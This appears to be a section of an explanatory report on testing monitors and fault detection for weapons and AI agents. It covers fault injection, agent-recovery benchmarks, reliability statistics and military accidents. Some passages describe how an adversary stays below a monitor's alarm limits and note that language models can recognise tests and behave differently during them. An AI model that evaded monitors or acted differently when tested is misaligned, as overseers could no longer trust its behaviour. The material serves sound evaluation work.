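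An enemy who knows the alarm limits can stay below them. Suppose a drone's position readings scatter with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and its cumulative sum test has an allowance of half that, or five metres. A false signal that shifts the position by a steady five metres may escape detection for a very long time. This does little harm if the drone keeps 50 metres from the edge of its permitted area. The allowance therefore limits how far an enemy can mislead the drone unnoticed, provided the test compares the readings with a reference that is independent of the satellite signal.

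A weapon can respond to an alarm by restricting what it is allowed to do, instead of ignoring the alarm or shutting down. For example, an air-defence battery that detects possible errors in its classifications could keep engaging ballistic missiles that two separate radars have confirmed, but require a person's approval to fire at anything else. An enemy who provoked the alarm would gain less than if the battery shut down completely, and a false track from one radar's interference would no longer be enough to launch a missile.

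## Testing whether the monitoring works

The Pentagon's directive calls for testing that gives sufficient confidence in a weapon. Ordinary operation gives little confidence in a monitor, because a month without alarms can mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitor missed a fault. Testers therefore cause faults on purpose and record what happens, a method called fault injection.

### Injecting faults

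1. List the errors that matter. Start from the actions that nobody can undo and the outcomes that operators will not accept, then add errors from incident reports and from the system's own logs.
2. Inject a fault that produces each error, in a copy of the system where it can do no harm. Vary the moment, since a fault halfway through an action may have different effects from one before it.
3. Run the same task from the same starting state without the fault. This shows whether the system would have failed anyway and whether the alarm would have sounded anyway.
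4. Record whether the monitor noticed the fault, how late, whether the response was right, and how many false alarms came with it.
5. Count an alarm as a miss if it comes after the longest acceptable detection delay. An average delay is misleading on its own, because it leaves out the faults that the monitor never noticed.
6. Score silent faults separately from faults that announce themselves with an error message or a dead sensor.

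Suppose a team injects 50 faults into the depot vehicle. Forty of them are obvious, such as an unplugged camera, and ten are silent, such as a camera that keeps sending an old image with a new time stamp.

| Type of fault | Injected | Caught in time | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 40 | 40 | 100% | 91–100% |
| Silent | 10 | 5 | 50% | 19–81% |
| All | 50 | 45 | 90% | 78–97% |

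The interval is the range of true catch rates that fit the result. A monitor with a true rate of 78 per cent would catch 45 or more of 50 faults in only about one test in 40, and one with a true rate of 97 per cent would catch 45 or fewer about as rarely.

The overall detection rate of 90 per cent depends on which faults the team chose. If half the faults in service are silent, the same monitor will catch about 75 per cent. A gap like this is realistic, since the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reported explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values.

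Catching 360 of 400 faults would narrow the overall interval to about 87–93 per cent, but only if the tests are independent. Injecting the same fault into the same task 20 times mostly measures the same case repeatedly.

The fault-free runs need to be long too, because a monitor that gives no false alarms in 100 hours could still give about 22 in a 30-day run.

### Whether the response repairs the damage

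Noticing a fault is of little use if the response makes things worse. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a fault that produces a visible error. An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent repeats the request, the customer pays twice.

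The main experiment used two small Llama models on 12 tasks involving payments, databases, cloud services and similar systems. It paired each run that had a fault with a fault-free run using the same random seed. A checking program examined the final state and counted the changes made in outside services, so a duplicate payment counted as a failure even if the task looked finished.

Without the fault, the agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs, or 83.5 per cent. With it, they succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406, or 46.7 per cent. The pairing excludes tasks that the agents could not do even without the fault.

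Sah and colleagues then tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. When these agents simply retried after an error, they recovered in only 21 per cent of the cases they could otherwise solve. Attaching an identifier to each request lets a service recognise a repeat, but only three of the 12 tasks used a service that supported this, and recovery rose to just 33 per cent. When the researchers added this support to the services for all 12 tasks, without changing the models, recovery reached 97 per cent with no duplicates.

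The methods also ranked differently depending on when the fault occurred. The table shows how often the two commercial models recovered on four of the tasks.

| When the fault occurred | Retry | Retry with an identifier | Check the state, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| During the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

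Injecting faults only before the change would have made all three methods look equally good. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main study, so its advantage needs confirmation.

The experiment also shows why independent cases matter. In the main study, identifiers raised recovery by 10.7 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 24 points. The study included thousands of runs but only 12 tasks, and rerunning a task with another random seed does not add an independent case.

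### Restoring an agent's own errors

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, object that most recovery tests inject errors that produce an obvious sign of failure, whereas an agent's own errors usually don't. For example, if an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success.

The researchers therefore collected real errors. Ten open-weight models made 4,568 attempts at 487 tasks, and a program flagged changes that departed from each task's reference solution. From these changes, the researchers selected 129 errors and saved the state and history immediately after each one. Other models then continued from each saved point with one of four levels of help.

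A model fully recovered if it corrected the error, damaged nothing else and finished the task. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error, follow the rules and make no false claims.

| What the model learned about the error | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: fully recovered | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
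| That an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| What it changed and how to repair it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

A bare warning to the agent changed almost nothing, and most models did no better when they knew which action was wrong. A monitor that sends its alarm back to the agent therefore needs to include a repair plan, or the alarm should go to somebody who can make one.

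The recovery rates understate performance because some errors could not be fixed. Before the test, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and classified the other 57 as unknown. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted two of the three groups of tasks. In those two, it fully recovered from 54 per cent of the errors with a demonstrated fix when it had a repair plan.

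Task success was a poor substitute for checking the repair. In a group of tasks with everyday apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, sometimes a duplicate payment. In another group, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with a plan later undid the correction, so a tester also has to check the state at the end of the run.

Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. In the nine cases where they could identify that moment, the wrong action itself made repair impossible, so even an instant alarm would have come too late.

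The 129 errors do not show how often agents make such mistakes, and most models ran each case only once per level of help. Most models also started from another model's history, so the results may not apply to a model repairing its own work.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) combined real and injected errors and compared recent ones with errors that had spread over several rounds. GPT-4o's average score for planning, diagnosis and repair fell from 51.5 to 44.7 once the errors had spread, while its task success fell only from 92.2 to 91.5 per cent. Tests should therefore let some injected faults run for a while before the system can repair them.

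A team can test the monitoring with both injected faults and errors saved from its own logs. Injecting faults lets the team control their type and timing, while the saved errors are as hard to notice as those that will occur in service.

### Counting failure-free hours

Fault injection covers only the faults on the list. To estimate how often a system fails for any reason, a team has to run it and count the failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

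e^(−λt).

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, the team needs a test that a system at exactly that rate would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

t = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 hours.

The test requires a total of 30,000 operating hours, which would take one unit almost three and a half years or a hundred units 12.5 days. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 47,000 hours.

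A good system can easily fail this test. One that fails on average once in 30,000 hours is three times better than required, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of running for 30,000 hours without a failure.

Because none of the hundred units runs for longer than 12.5 days, the test would also miss a fault that appears only after a month of running. Similarly, 3,750 Patriot batteries running for eight hours each would have produced 30,000 failure-free hours, although all of them would have lost their targets after 20 hours of running.

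Running fewer units for longer helps. If 21 units run for 60 days, the total is still about 30,000 hours, and half of those hours come after the first month. If there are no failures, the test shows that the failure rate in that later period is below one in about 5,000 hours.

Testers can also start a system in an aged state, with its clock set forward, its disk nearly full or a long history in its context. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), note that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers have to put the system into a state typical of each point in the mission and test it there. This takes even more testing than when the failure rate is constant.

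An hour of operation counts as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the team relies on the system's own monitor to count failures, the ones it misses make the record look better than it is.

### When failures must be extremely rare

Butler and Finelli examined a much stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. This implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so one unit would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce its first failure, and 10,000 units running at once would take 114 years.

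Extrapolating from the bugs engineers have already fixed may not shorten the test enough to make it practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first bug was fixed to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

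Adding a second program raises the earlier problem again, because tests cannot show that two programs fail independently when failures are this rare. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But even if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not show it happening.

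Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe diminishing returns from testing. In test data from a military-style command and control system, increasing the total test time almost twelvefold raised the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

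They also argued that a target of one failure in a billion hours is not absurdly cautious. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and many other systems on each aircraft can also fail.

Faster computers have weakened the argument somewhat. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the program that checks each answer. If that program misses one wrong answer in 1,000, running a billion more tests will not make it more reliable.

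Littlewood and Strigini argue that failure probabilities for design faults are hard to avoid, because anyone who claims that one set of practices is safer than another is making a claim about how often accidents happen. They disagree both with safety engineers who reject these probabilities as wasteful and likely to encourage self-delusion, and with those who cite the impossibility of proof to defend certification based on good working practices. They add that the numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence.

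Their most useful suggestion is to estimate the probability that a program has no relevant faults at all. Suppose that proofs and reviews justify 99 per cent confidence that a small shutdown program is perfect, and that tests show it would fail at most once in 10,000 demands if it isn't. Its overall chance of failure on a demand is then at most

0.01 × 0.0001 = one in a million.

The 99 per cent figure is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

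Proof and reliability analysis favour small monitors. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that these methods are practical only if engineers design the system for them, with few interacting components. A short program that cuts the power after 20 hours can meet that condition, but a large language model that judges an agent's behaviour has too many interacting components.

### What operators find after the tests

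An acceptance test checks a system against its written requirements, so it won't show that a requirement is missing. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces military accidents to the waterfall model of software development, in which requirements, design, programming and testing follow in sequence. Operators give feedback only at the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

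In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display showed altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind, had argued for a rate indicator during development. He told Ding that the Navy's review of the software requirements was one meeting that lasted a few hours.

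Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, operational tests had shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor included it in operators' training.

A test of the alarms alone would have missed how the crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* used its steering system before the ship's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. Operators told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen that controlled the steering, to avoid accidental rudder changes. They also ignored fault notifications because the displays were hard to interpret. The commander usually ran the system in a backup mode that removed some of its safeguards.

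As a contrast, Ding describes the software the US Air Force used to plan flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers, a unit called Kessel Run, worked in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers made several repairs within 12 hours, while liaison officers relayed what users needed.

The three accidents make a plausible case that operators know things developers don't, but they don't show how much early feedback reduces accidents. All of Ding's cases are American, and each accident had several causes, such as severe fatigue on the *McCain*. The successful case covers a single mission, and Ding accepts that continuous updates may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

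Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from earlier failure-free hours, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time without a failure. A sensible compromise is to update displays and procedures often but keep the small program that stops the system unchanged for as long as possible.

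### Signs that a monitor will fail in use

A monitor may pass a fault-injection test because the injected faults are easier to notice than real ones. To check this, a team can collect real errors found in other ways, such as through customer complaints or audits, and count how many the monitor flagged. If it flagged 8 of 20, its catch rate in use is probably between 19 and 64 per cent, even if it caught 90 per cent of the injected faults.

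Test runs are also often shorter than real ones. The team should compare the longest run in the test with the longest in the operating logs, and repeat the comparison every few months, because operators tend to extend the runs of a system that works well. If the real runs are longer, the test doesn't show whether the monitoring works during the extra hours.

When a monitor stops raising alarms, somebody may have muted it. Suppose a monitor averaged two false alarms a month during testing and has given none in the three months since. If nothing had changed, the chance of three months without a false alarm would be e^(−6), or about one in 400. The settings in use may differ from the tested ones, or the messages may no longer reach anybody. Injecting a harmless fault into the live system every month tests the whole path from the sensor to the person on duty.

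Finally, a system or its crew may behave differently during a test. Before the *Vincennes* accident, government auditors found that Aegis crews could work out the direction, timing and type of test threats. Targets came from a predictable area, and other aircraft left it shortly before a test began. Language models can also recognise tests, and their training data may include public test tasks. Testers can reduce both problems by using unpublished tasks and by placing faults at random points in ordinary work, without revealing to the crew or the model which runs contain a fault.
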